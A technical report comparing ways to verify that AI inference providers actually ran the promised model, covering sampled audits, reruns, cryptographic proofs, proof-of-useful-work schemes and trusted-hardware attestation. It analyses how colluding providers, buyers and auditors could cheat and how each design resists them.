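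The auditor flags a response only on strong evidence, which keeps the estimated rate of false accusations below 1 in 100,000 but means that a single audit often misses a fake. In the main tests, audits caught between 42 and 99 per cent of responses from a substitute model, but only 1.3 to 10.3 per cent of responses generated at reduced precision. If a provider fakes 10 per cent of its responses and an audit catches only one fake in 100, the auditor needs about 3,000 audits for a 95 per cent chance of catching the provider, compared with the earlier figure of 29, which assumed that every check was conclusive.

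Recording the scores slows ordinary service by at most 1 per cent. Each proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the response, even though the prototype runs the proofs on trusted hardware instead of using purely cryptographic methods. Three thousand proofs therefore take as long as generating 1.2 to 2.7 million responses. That is little extra work for a provider that sells a billion responses a month, but a lot for one that sells 10 million.

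*IMMACULATE* is not designed to catch providers that cheat on less than 10 per cent of requests, because they gain little. A provider that reduced the precision of 1 per cent of its responses would have about a 26 per cent chance of being caught in 3,000 audits, if each audit of a reduced-precision response had a 1 per cent chance of detecting it. The provider in the earlier example would risk $5 million of future profit to gain $1,500 a month from cheating at that rate.

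That argument holds only if the faked responses cost no more than average to compute. A provider could fake the most expensive 1 per cent, such as long searches for a proof, and save far more than 1 per cent of its costs. Auditors can counter this by checking expensive responses more often.

A provider might also serve customers a cheaper model and use the promised one only for anyone who looks like an auditor. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes preventing this by making the provider commit to a record of the model's internal activity before it learns what the auditor will ask about.

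### Rerunning responses on other machines

When the model's weights are public, an auditor can rerun a response on other machines and compare the computation. This works as well for a failed search as for a correct answer, because the auditor doesn't have to judge the quality of the result.

However, two machines can get different results from the same model and input even when both providers are honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and which other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change which token the model picks, and after that the two texts may have little in common.

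*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) avoids these differences by fixing the chip type, the software versions, the order of the additions and the random numbers used to choose tokens. In 10,000 runs on one type of Nvidia chip, every result was identical, but none matched the results from an older Nvidia model. Verifiers therefore need the same kind of chip as the provider, but they can settle a dispute by checking whether two files are the same.

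In their system, anyone can question a response for a limited time after the provider publishes an encrypted copy. In a light audit, a few verifiers rerun the request, with no penalty attached. In a full challenge, a committee whose members are chosen in proportion to their deposits reruns the request and votes. Unless two thirds of the committee reproduce the provider's answer, the provider forfeits some of its deposit, and part of that money goes to the challenger and the verifiers.

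Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VeriLLM* that the rerun takes about 1 per cent of the computation needed to generate the response. The provider has to generate text one token at a time, but the verifier already has the finished text and can run all of it through the model in one pass. The verifier then compares the model's internal numbers with those the provider recorded, and accepts small differences within limits based on tests with different machines.

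Running finished text through the large model takes little compute, so a provider could have a small model write the answer and then run it through the large model to obtain genuine internal numbers. Verifiers therefore also check that the large model would have chosen the tokens in the answer. The reported tests show a clear difference between the full-precision model and a compressed copy, but they cover only one model, which has 7 billion parameters.

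Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Proof of Sampling*, usually need only one other machine. A randomly chosen server answers the request, and with probability a, a second random server answers it too. If r is the share of servers that would collude with the first, R is the payment for an honest answer and S is the penalty for a false one, honesty pays when

a > c / ((1 − r)(R + S)).

If faking costs nothing, a server that fakes its answer saves c, the cost of computing it. The server loses R + S only if the network has a second server recheck the request and that server isn't colluding. If computing costs 1 cent and the total loss is $1, the network has to recheck about 1.1 per cent of requests to remove the gain from faking when a tenth of the servers collude, and 2 per cent when half do.

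### When the buyer is an accomplice

A buyer who shares in the gain from faking won't complain, and may obstruct an audit. Zhang and Wang argue that a rational buyer never colludes with a server. In their design, the buyer sends the request to a second server and compares the two answers. In return, it gets a discount and an answer it can trust. But a buyer who wants only the computation record doesn't need a trustworthy answer, and a relying party may pay it far more for the record than the discount is worth. Such a buyer could skip the second server or falsely report that the answers matched.

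*IMMACULATE* has a different gap because the provider knows who its accomplice is, even though it can't tell auditors from ordinary customers. It can fake only the accomplice's requests and serve everyone else honestly, so the auditors would never find a fake, however many responses they bought.

To catch colluders, auditors have to select from all recorded responses, whoever the buyer was. The Open Inference Market does this with its public log. In EigenAI's design, anyone can issue a challenge, and VeriLLM assigns verifiers at random without waiting for a complaint. The log also has to be complete. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes a billing audit that matches every request a provider accepts to a settled receipt. An auditor can't rerun a request without the prompt, so the rules should treat a missing prompt as a failed audit. Otherwise, colluders could avoid being caught by discarding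 the prompt.

Colluders can also gain more from each fake than the Open Inference Market allows for. If a relying party pays 5 cents for the record of a 1-cent response, the minimum audit rate is about five times too low. Raising it fivefold would cut the acceptable rate of false accusations from 0.9 to 0.18 per cent. Because the money only passes between them, colluders could also agree on a very low price, which would leave the provider with almost no unpaid earnings to lose.

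The relying party can fix both problems by holding back its own payments for the same period and cancelling them if an audit finds a fake. The amount at stake then grows with the value of the records. Audits would still not catch real computation on pointless requests, because a rerun would confirm that the computation took place.

### Auditors who skip the work or take bribes

When nearly all providers are honest, an auditor who approves every response without rerunning it will nearly always be right. Researchers call this the verifier's dilemma, and it gets worse as audits deter more cheating. Rewards paid only from forfeited deposits don't solve it. If one response in 100,000 is fake and a rerun costs 1 cent, an auditor who picks responses at random needs about $1,000 per fake found to break even. Alves and colleagues suggest using customers' fees to pay small bounties for light audits,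 so that auditors can earn something even when nobody cheats.

Wang and colleagues require verifiers to show that they reran the computation. Each verifier has to commit to the internal numbers from its own run before it sees the provider's. It then has to reveal a random selection of them. A verifier that skipped the rerun won't have these numbers and loses money. A dishonest provider could secretly send its own numbers to a lazy verifier, but if those came from a cheaper model, they wouldn't match the numbers from honest verifiers on the same committee.

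Bribery is harder to prevent, because the deposit that deters a provider from cheating also makes it willing to pay a large bribe. In the Open Inference Market example, a detected fake costs the provider $140, while an auditor might earn only a few cents for rerunning a 1-cent response. The provider could offer the auditor $100 for a favourable verdict and still save $40.

The network can choose auditors at random after the provider has delivered its answer, so that the provider can't know in advance whom to bribe. Using several auditors also helps. If a tenth of the servers are accomplices, a single random auditor is an accomplice 10 per cent of the time, but three are all accomplices only about 0.1 per cent of the time. These figures assume that auditors decide whether to collude before the network selects them. A provider could instead announce that it will pay any auditor who approves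 its work, and then it wouldn't need to know their names.

Designers usually assume that enough auditors will be honest. Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the deposits during any challenge. Wang and colleagues assume an honest majority across the whole network, and let a disputed verdict go to a second, newly drawn committee in case dishonest verifiers dominate the first. An earlier version of their protocol needed only one honest verifier for each request. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* explicitly assumes honest auditors for its results and leaves collusion among them as an open problem, though it suggests that several auditors could check each other. BeeNet's operator does the audits itself.

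Alves and colleagues expect that, as a last resort, the people whose coins secure the system would split the underlying ledger and penalise verifiers who approved a false result. Coin holders might do this after a fraud large enough to threaten the network, but they would be unlikely to do so over a fake response that cost someone a few cents. Colluders who kept each fraud small could therefore avoid this penalty even if their total gain was large.

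A relying party loses money on every fake record, so it has more reason than anyone else to want honest audits. It could hire auditors from outside the network and pay them the same fee whatever they find. It would then not have to assume that most of the network's verifiers are honest, but its auditors would still need the prompts and, for a closed model, the provider's help.

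## The case for proof of computation

An auditor who reruns a response may be lazy, mistaken or bribed, and can't rerun a closed model without the provider's help. Supporters of proof of computation want the provider to attach to its response a cryptographic proof that anyone can check with a program on an ordinary computer. A relying party can run that program itself, so it doesn't have to trust an auditor, a committee of deposit holders or the maker of the provider's chips. Bribing one checker achieves little, because others can run the same check.

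A proof, like a rerun, works as well for a failed search as for a legal memo. The main objection is that proving a response can take a hundred times as much computing as generating it, so most recent work is on ways to prove only part of a run.

### How a provider proves part of a run

The method starts with a commitment, which fixes some data without revealing it. The provider puts the data through a hash function, a program that turns any amount of data into a short string. Changing one number in the data changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same string. A provider that publishes the string for its weights therefore can't swap the weights later. If it mixes in a secret random number before hashing, outsiders can't learn anything about the weights from the string.

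The provider arranges the data as a tree so that it can reveal individual values later. It hashes each value, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string is left. A million values take 20 rounds of pairing. The provider can then show that a value was in the data by revealing it along with 20 strings, which let anyone recompute the final string.

A proof then takes six steps.

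1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, once for each model.
2. While it answers a request, it records the intermediate values that the model computes. This record is the trace.
3. After answering, it publishes a commitment to the trace, tied to the request and the response.
4. A random number that the provider could not have predicted picks out some parts of the run.
5. For each of those parts, the provider proves that the recorded results follow from the recorded inputs and the committed weights.
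6. The verifier checks these proofs against the commitments.

The order matters, because a provider that knew the selection in advance could do only the selected parts honestly.

Most of the work in a model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much easier than computing it. Suppose a provider says that W times X equals Y, where each is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers. Recomputing the product takes 64 billion multiplications. A verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers r and compare W(Xr) with Yr, which takes 48 million. If Y is wrong, the two results almost never match. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) uses this test as a diagnostic and notes that the verifier needs the weights to run it.

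A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check the computation while the weights stay secret. The provider turns the arithmetic into equations between whole numbers, hides the values behind random masks, and answers random challenges about the masked equations. A false equation will almost certainly make the answers inconsistent. When all the equations are true, the verifier learns that they are true but nothing more about the weights.

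The verifier also needs enough random checks. Let w be the share of the work that the provider skipped or faked, and m the number of checks. If each check picks a piece of work with a chance proportional to its computing cost, it misses the faked part with probability 1 − w. If the checks are independent, they all miss with probability

(1 − w)^m.

A provider that fakes half the work escapes ten checks about once in 1,000 attempts. One that fakes a tenth escapes ten checks 35 per cent of the time, and it takes 44 checks to reduce that to 1 per cent. Reaching 1 per cent takes 459 checks if the provider fakes only a hundredth. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the model, which is why sampling is attractive for large models.

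### FlashProve-Next

Song's FlashProve-Next (November 2026) is designed for closed models, whose developers want to hide the weights, the instructions they add to each prompt, the reasoning, and even the number of layers. A valid proof shows that the provider holds a trace that fits the committed model and settings, and that this trace produced the response to the request. It also shows that the shares of faulty work and of tokens chosen against the rules are both below published limits. The committed settings include the instructions that implement each level of reasoning effort, so a provider can't secretly turn a high-effort request into a low-effort one.

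Song assumes that the provider may choose the requests, discard and retry proofs in private, and collude with customers. A proof that depended on an honest buyer would therefore be of little use to a relying party.

#### Allowing for rounding

Earlier systems mostly prove the computation of a version of the model rewritten in whole-number arithmetic. Real chips round fractions, so on a long response the rewritten model may choose a different token from the one the customer received. An honest provider then can't produce a proof. Song leaves the provider's usual software in place. Each check recomputes one small step from its recorded inputs and allows for the largest rounding error a chip could make when running that step correctly.

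In tests on five models, all of the roughly 1.85 million pieces of matrix arithmetic and related steps from honest runs fell within the allowance. But the allowance depends on the software settings, and under one common default, some honest results on two small models exceeded it by a factor of more than 30. Changing that setting and one other reduced serving speed by 1 to 3 per cent.

The checks detect lower precision, which IMMACULATE's audits usually missed. When Song replaced a small model with another, or reduced its weights to eight or four bits, the system's accounting marked all of the computation as faulty.

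#### How many checks

Drawing all the checks from a single pool would leave the answer poorly covered. If a prompt has 10,000 tokens and the answer has 500, generating the answer is only about 5 per cent of the computing. A provider could process the prompt honestly, write the answer with a small model, and still do 95 per cent of the work correctly. Song therefore draws separate checks on the processing of the prompt, the computing behind the answer, and the choice of each token. The checks on token choice are meant to catch a provider that has a small model write the answer and then runs the finished text through the large one.

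The number of checks depends on who picks them. In one mode, the provider hashes its own commitment, and the result determines which checks are made. Nobody else has to take part, but the provider can change a detail, commit again and see whether the new selection suits it better. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts over the life of the service. With 105 checks in a pool, a provider that faked half of that pool has a 1/2¹⁰⁵ chance of escaping detection on each attempt. Over 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance is at most 2⁶⁴/2¹⁰⁵, or 1/2⁴¹, less than one in a trillion. The three pools together need 315 checks.

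In the other mode, an outsider supplies the random number after the provider has committed. Song then allows for far fewer attempts and accepts a risk of about one in a million, so 51 checks in each pool, 153 in total, are enough.

#### The tolerance for missing work

The default tolerance lets a provider leave out just under half of the work in each pool, though the formula suggests this is a worst case. If an outsider picks 51 checks, a provider that skipped 10 per cent of a pool would go undetected about once in 216 attempts. The threshold matters more when the provider picks its own checks and can retry in private.

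The table shows how much a lower threshold adds to the cost of the proof. The last column gives the largest reward that leaves no profit for colluders who skip as much work as the threshold allows. It uses the earlier example, in which an honest response costs $1 and fees are 5 cents.

| Share of work that may be missing | Checks | Proving cost compared with the default | Safe reward per record |
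|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 | $0.55 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 | $0.75 |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 | $0.85 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 | $0.95 |

#### Proving and checking times

Song has produced proofs of complete responses for two fairly small models, each on a single graphics card.

| Model | Checks | Time to produce the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
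| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, first version of the system | 315 | 65 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, newer version and a larger card | 153 | 9.5 minutes | 11 seconds |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, newer version and a larger card | 6 | 4.5 minutes | 7 seconds |

The 4-billion-parameter run was a development test with six checks, far too few for a strong guarantee. For a model with 30 billion parameters, Song proved one component in 1.5 seconds. That test revealed some of the weights and did not link the result to an answer a customer received, so its speed is a poor guide to how long a full proof would take.

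The 9.5-minute proof took about 103 times as long as generating the response. Song proposes recording every response but proving only 1 per cent of them. The proofs would still use about as much computing as serving the customers. Recording also slowed the service by 1 to 13 per cent in tests on the 4-billion-parameter model.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

Whatever the threshold, the guarantee doesn't cover some ways a provider could save computation. A provider that studied the checks could build an artificial run that passes them with much less work. On long prompts, it could leave out work whose effect is smaller than the rounding allowance, and Song wants providers to publish an estimate of how much this could save. The proof also can't show whether a model stopped reasoning early because the question was easy or because its developer had trained it to.

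Song considers artificial runs too exotic to be worth preventing. That is reasonable when someone reads the response, since the text might be nonsense. But colluders who want only the record don't care what the text says, so they have more reason than an ordinary provider to try artificial runs.

Song had a computer check many parts of the mathematical argument, but nobody has yet proved that the software that builds the proofs matches it. There is also no complete argument that the newer, faster version keeps every secret.

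### Full proofs, sampled layers and opened paths

Other researchers have made different compromises between certainty, cost and secrecy.

A full proof covers every step of the model, usually in a rewritten form. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a well-known full-proof system, takes around 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters. The Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* gives times of 388 seconds to prove and 2.4 seconds to check for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The most efficient full-proof system that Song knows of is FlashProve, by Rinberg and colleagues. According to Song, it has proved a run of a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof took about 72 times as long as a fast server needs to read the prompt, after adjusting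 for the number of chips. The provider has to publish the model's architecture, but not its weights.

#### Sampled layers

Lim and Yong prove only some layers. Their prototype builds on the full-proof system in *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026). The prototype divides a run into chunks, about two per layer, and the provider commits to the values at every boundary. The verifier always checks the first and last chunks, which tie the run to the prompt and the answer, along with a random selection of the others.

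For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, there were 163 chunks, and the verifier picked three of the 161 in the middle. If exactly one of those 161 is false, the chance of picking it is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent, and finding it with 95 per cent probability would take 160 independent audits of the same fault. If half the middle chunks are false, three checks find at least one about seven times in eight, and if the provider used an unrelated model throughout, any check should fail. The method is therefore much better at catching wholesale substitution than a small change. Lim and Yong calculate that deterring a single false chunk would require a penalty of about 54 times the gain from faking it, even if the verifier audited every response.

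Committing to the values and proving five chunks took 21 minutes, and checking the proof took 46 seconds. But running the model in whole-number arithmetic beforehand took 13.5 hours on a machine with two terabytes of memory, for a text of at most eight tokens. A provider couldn't serve the normal model and prove the whole-number one afterwards, because in tests on a much smaller model the two versions chose the same next token only 85 per cent of the time.

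Lim and Yong's method takes less time per request when it proves several requests together. On the smaller model, a joint proof of 12 requests took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for 12 separate proofs. All 12 requests share one selection of chunks, so the joint proof counts as only one audit. The prototype is not designed to keep the weights secret. Lim and Yong work for a company that plans to use the method in its own network.

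#### Opened paths

Anchuri and colleagues, several of whom work at the blockchain company Offchain Labs, avoid heavy cryptography. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run. The verifier picks a random number in the model's output, asks for the values that fed into it, and recomputes that number from them using the committed weights. It then picks one of those values at random and repeats the check until it reaches the prompt.

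The researchers first considered checking isolated values. In their experiments, a substitute model's values usually revealed the substitution only in the later layers, so an isolated check often examined values that looked correct. A path always passes through the later layers and ends at a prompt the provider can't change.

Producing such a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes, though the proof is larger. In tests on an image classifier and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the researchers tried several ways of forging a trace, and none passed. These tests don't rule out a cleverer forgery. The formal guarantee covers only a provider that ran a model with substantially different behaviour, so it gives less assurance against a slightly less precise copy of the right model. The verifier also sees some of the model's internal values, which a developer of a closed model might not accept.

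The same researchers describe a way to settle disputes with less computation when two providers have run the same request and at least one is honest. The verifier compares their traces at the halfway point, then at the middle of the half where they first diverge, and so on. A trace of a billion steps takes about 30 comparisons, after which the verifier recomputes one step. Colluders would defeat this method by supplying both providers.

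| Method | What it checks | Largest test | Time to prove | Designed to hide the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof, zkLLM | Every step | 13 billion parameters | About 15 minutes | Yes |
| Full proof, FlashProve | Every step | 400 billion parameters | About 72 times the reading of the prompt | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Random parts of the normal run | 4 billion parameters, with six checks | 4.5 minutes | Yes |
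| Sampled layers (Lim and Yong) | 5 of 163 chunks | 70 billion parameters, at most eight tokens | 21 minutes, after a 13.5-hour run | No |
| Opened paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | Random paths through the run | 7 billion parameters | Milliseconds | No |

None of these methods is ready for use on every response from the largest models. For large open models, opened paths look closest to everyday use because the weights are already public and the overhead is small, but they still need testing on models well above 7 billion parameters. For large closed models, FlashProve's result suggests that a provider could feasibly prove an occasional response, perhaps one disputed by a customer or picked at random by an auditor. The provider would have to reveal its architecture and accept whole-number arithmetic. FlashProve-Next would remove both requirements, but nobody has yet shown that it works at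 that size.

### Proof of arithmetic and proof of an answer

Some networks offer a weaker kind of proof that buyers could easily mistake for these. Bitcoin miners show that they have spent computing power by solving puzzles with no other purpose. In a proof of useful work, the puzzle is a computation that somebody might want done anyway.

*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) presents a scheme built around matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI. A participant chooses two matrices, A and B. The rules determine two "noise" matrices, E and F, from A, B and a number the participant could not have known in advance. The participant then multiplies A + E by B + F in small blocks and hashes the intermediate results. If the hash is below a threshold, the participant wins that round.

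The noise prevents participants from saving work by choosing easy matrices, such as ones full of zeros. Each noise matrix is the product of an n × r matrix and an r × n matrix, with r much smaller than n. Removing its effect from the result takes about n²r operations, compared with n³ for the multiplication itself, and leaves the product of A and B. A firm that was already multiplying these matrices to run a model could therefore earn coins with almost no extra computation. The scheme's security depends on the unproved assumption that a certain set of related random equations is hard to solve.

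Such a proof shows that someone multiplied two matrices, but not that the matrices came from a model or that the model produced a particular answer. Pearl, a network that uses this design, has shown how much this limitation matters. It launched in late April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *New AI compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush*, and set off a short rush to buy or rent suitable chips.

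For *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work*, Basu (2026) wrote a program that fed Pearl random matrices and ran no model. A group of participants who share their rewards accepted 44 of its results. This was expected because Pearl's own sample program uses random matrices, and its designers say that participants choose their own matrices. Filtering for the statistical pattern of real model weights wouldn't help much, because Basu found that random numbers with a similar pattern take no more computation to generate than unpatterned ones.

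Basu also examined the most widely used Pearl program and found no recognisable trace of software for running language models. Its memory use also looked like that of plain multiplication. From this, Basu concludes that the whole network, equivalent to about 320,000 graphics cards, produces no useful AI computation. This conclusion is less well supported than the first finding, because a program can hide what it contains and the survey of participants covered about a fifth of the network. But participants do have an incentive not to run real models, since Basu estimates that running one alongside would cut their output of proofs by 10 to 30 per cent.

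Such a proof would give a relying party no evidence about an AI response, because colluders could write any text they liked and attach a proof from random matrices.

*Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar, 2026) closes this gap by making a user's question part of the puzzle. A participant picks a waiting question at random, runs a public model on it, encrypts the answer for the user, and enters a lottery with the encrypted answer. The winner must supply a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted text is the model's output for that question. The proof is evidence about an answer and not just about arithmetic, but the winner must again do the computation that a full proof requires. Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar tested the design with GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, and four simulated participants on one computer.

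### Randomness that neither colluder chose

Even a perfect proof can mislead a relying party if it describes an old computation. To prevent this, Song's system has the buyer send a fresh number and the provider add a random number of its own, but a colluding buyer and provider can both reuse old numbers.

The relying party should therefore supply the number itself, before the computation starts. It could also require a public random number that didn't exist until a stated time, which would show that the run took place after that time. *SEDULity* (2025) uses the same idea in a network whose participants must work unpredictable values into the computation as they go, so that nobody can copy a solution or use it twice. Wong and colleagues likewise derive the number from the latest entry in the ledger, the question and the participant's identity. They relax this rule for participants who lose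 the lottery but still want a fee for their answer. Those participants can choose the number themselves, so if an accomplice repeated a question, they might not have to run the model again, though they would still have to produce a new proof.

Even when the number is fresh, some of the computation may be reused. Providers often store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when a later prompt starts the same way. Song's system counts this reused work in full, because an honest provider may also reuse it. Colluders who sent the same long prompt many times would therefore receive records of much more computing than they had done. A relying party can protect itself by paying only for newly generated tokens and for prompts it hasn't seen before.

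Wong and colleagues take a stricter approach and add a little random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt. This slightly changes every later value, so stored work can't be reused. In their tests on GPT-2, two runs on the same prompt almost always produced different tokens within the first few words. The method suits a network that wants to make participants do the work, but it suits buyers less because the answer no longer comes from exactly the advertised model.

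After the computation, the relying party needs a second random number to pick the parts that the provider must prove. If colluders pick the parts, they can alter a faked trace until the selection misses the faults. Lim and Yong found that each attempt took about 12.5 milliseconds for GPT-2. They propose that an outside service record one commitment for each request and release the random number only afterwards. If the service accepted several commitments for the same request, colluders could prepare many and keep one whose faults the selection missed. In Song's version, the customer or an auditor keeps the provider's commitment before anyone releases the number. An accomplice can't be trusted to do this, so the relying party or a public log has to keep the commitment.

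#### Selling one proof twice

A proof remains valid for anyone who receives it, so colluders could run one computation honestly and sell the record to several parties who rely on such proofs. Suppose two donors each agree to pay $1.10 for a recorded search that costs $1 to run, with 5 cents in fees per sale. The colluders gain $1.10 if they run the search once and sell it to both donors, compared with 10 cents if they run it separately for each. The donors would not notice the reuse if they kept separate lists of past proofs.

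If each donor supplied its own random number, the second donor would reject a proof made for the first. The colluders might combine both numbers into one, so each donor should insist on a request that contains its own number and nothing else from outside. A simpler option is a shared register that stores a fingerprint of every proof someone has paid for, which relying parties check before paying. Wong and colleagues' ledger similarly marks each question as finished when it receives its first valid answer. The register works only if someone other than the colluders runs it and all the relying parties use it.

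Selling a record twice isn't always fraud. A second foundation may be glad to buy the report of a failed search for less than the cost of repeating it. Resale should therefore be allowed, but the register should show earlier sales. A buyer who wants only the information can ignore those sales, while a donor who means to pay for new computing can refuse to buy a record that has already been sold.

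#### Whose weights, and who pays for the proof

Colluders might also commit to a model of their own. Lim and Yong warn that a commitment identifies a set of weights, not the name they are sold under. Other researchers have shown that a model with hidden weights can look large while needing little computing, so Lim and Yong do not claim that their proofs measure effort. A relying party should accept only a commitment it can trace to a known model. Anyone can compute the commitment for an open model from its published weights, but for a closed model the relying party depends on the developer, which is a problem if the developer is one of the colluders.

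Cost limits what proofs can do against collusion. At 103 times the cost of the response, a proof of a $1 response would cost about $103, and no relying party would demand one for every record worth $1.10. It would have to demand proofs for a few records chosen at random and treat a record as fake if its proof is missing. In the earlier example, colluders gain $1.04 from each faked record. If the relying party asks for a proof of one record in 100, deterring them requires a total loss of at least $104 for each missing proof, and the proofs cost the relying party an average of $1.03 per record. With one proof in 10,000 records, the average cost falls to about 1 cent, but the required loss rises to $10,400.

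A provider that sells millions of records can easily put up a deposit of that size, but a newcomer may not be able to. At today's prices, proof therefore works as a better spot check, one that needs no honest auditor but still needs a deposit. It would not stop colluders from doing real computation on pointless requests, since they could prove every step.

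## The case for trusted hardware

A proof of one response can take a hundred times as much computation as the response itself. Trusted hardware offers similar evidence with far less computation. It is a chip that isolates a program from the machine's operator and signs an attestation, a statement of what the chip loaded. Supporters point out that such chips already run large models at close to normal speed, so a relying party could ask for an attestation with every record instead of only for a small sample.

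Trusted hardware also makes collusion harder. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that it separates the company that runs the chip, such as Microsoft, from the company that secures it, such as Intel. A provider and a buyer can write a false receipt by themselves, but to obtain a false attestation they need the chip maker's help or a way to break the chip.

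### How attestation works

Cai and colleagues describe how to build an attested API, and *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a prototype for private chat. Combining the two descriptions gives a process with six steps.

1. The main processor starts a protected virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software, and hashes the software it loads. The resulting string is the measurement. The first program to load then checks the contents of the disk, so the measurement indirectly covers those too.
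2. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator never receives. A graphics chip in "confidential" mode extends the protection to the model's calculations, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange.
3. The program that serves the model hashes the weights as it loads them. It also creates a private key that never leaves the protected memory.
4. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a statement that includes this number, the measurement, the hash of the weights, and a public key for checking the program's signatures. The graphics chip signs a statement of its own.
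5. The verifier checks both signatures. Each chip has had its signing key since manufacture, and a certificate from the chip maker confirms that the key is genuine.
6. The verifier compares the measurement with the hash of a published program whose source code anyone can inspect.

Trusted hardware gives the verifier a chain of trust. The maker's root key certifies the chip's key, the chip's key certifies the program's key, and the program's key can sign responses.

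The program has to be public, but the weights can stay private. For a closed model, Cai and colleagues treat the name as an alias for a hash of the weights and check that the hash never changes. This check, like a cryptographic commitment, would expose a later substitution but not a model that was smaller than its name implied from the start. *Attestable Audit* (2026) partly addresses this by having a second attested program test the private weights and certify their scores together with their hash. Good scores are evidence of the model's ability, but not of its size.

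### Linking the attestation to one response

An attestation describes software but not the work the software then does. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) contrasts attestation with a "proof of execution", which is signed evidence that, after the verifier sent a challenge, a particular function ran to completion on a given input and produced a given output. A relying party needs similar evidence for each response.

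*Where Did My Tokens Go?* works out in detail what a billing record has to contain. Adapted for a relying party, the program's key should sign a record with

- a random number that the relying party chose;
- the hashes of the attestation, the program and the weights;
- the full request, including any hidden instructions and the effort setting;
- the response;
- separate counts of newly processed input, reused input, reasoning and output tokens;
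- hashes of the program's stored work before and after the request;
- the price.

The separate counts keep colluders from passing off reused input as new computation. The hashes of stored work let an auditor detect if the operator restored an old copy of the memory and resumed from it. If the relying party knows the model's size, it can estimate the amount of computation from the token counts.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* points out that a middleman can still charge twice for one call by replacing another valid receipt with a copy of that call's receipt. Relying parties therefore need the same kind of shared register that they need for cryptographic proofs.

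They should also check the signature on the record rather than rely on a secure connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the customer noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

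### Speed and availability

Biderman and colleagues explain that a graphics chip calculates as fast in confidential mode as in normal mode. The delay in confidential mode comes from encrypting the instructions and data that pass between the chip and the main processor.

Several groups have measured the effect on Nvidia's H100, the first graphics chip with such a mode. Their studies include *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), the second by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Anonym, a part of Mozilla. The table shows how much less work the chip did in a given time.

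| Study | Model and load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, one request at a time | 15.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, 64 requests at once | 2.9% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | 7 billion parameters, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang, Waqas and Smith | 30 billion parameters, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
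| Biderman and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, average over batch sizes | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, average over batch sizes | 0.3% |

The studies disagree about whether the loss is smaller or larger on busy machines. Cai and colleagues found that it shrank as requests increased, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that larger batches also reduce it on the newer H200. But Biderman and colleagues found that the loss grew significantly at batches of 32 or more.

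Differences in software may explain much of this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on the B200, a more recent Nvidia chip. The loss was 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Asad and Grunseid traced most of the larger loss to a small fixed delay each time the processor sends the graphics chip an instruction. Their software avoids this by sending many instructions together. Both work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of computing, so their lower figure needs independent confirmation.

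If a response normally costs $1 to compute, a 3 per cent loss of throughput raises the cost to about $1.03, and a 17.5 per cent loss raises it to $1.21. Attestation is therefore affordable for every record, unlike a cryptographic proof. But if a network paid $1.10 per record, honest providers would lose money at the higher cost unless customers also paid them.

Some companies already sell attested inference. Juraj Bednar, a programmer who wrote verification software for customers of one service, names three in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. Maple AI and Phala Network specialise in it, and Venice offers it as one option among several. Andrew Miller runs a public dashboard that tests about twenty providers every day and compares what they advertise with what their attestations prove.

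These services mainly promise privacy, and their attestations may not establish which model ran. When Bednar audited Venice, he could trace part of the chain of attested machines, but the measured claims did not cover the model weights or the serving software. The attestation also did not show whether someone had added a key that gave them full control of the protected machine. Such attestations give a customer worried about eavesdropping more assurance than a written promise would, but they give a relying party very little evidence about whether a large model reasoned for 10 million tokens.

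Nothing technical prevents a provider from measuring the weights as well. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main barrier, because providers must have the right chips, publish their serving software and choose to offer attestations. A provider with a good reputation may see little reason to make that effort.

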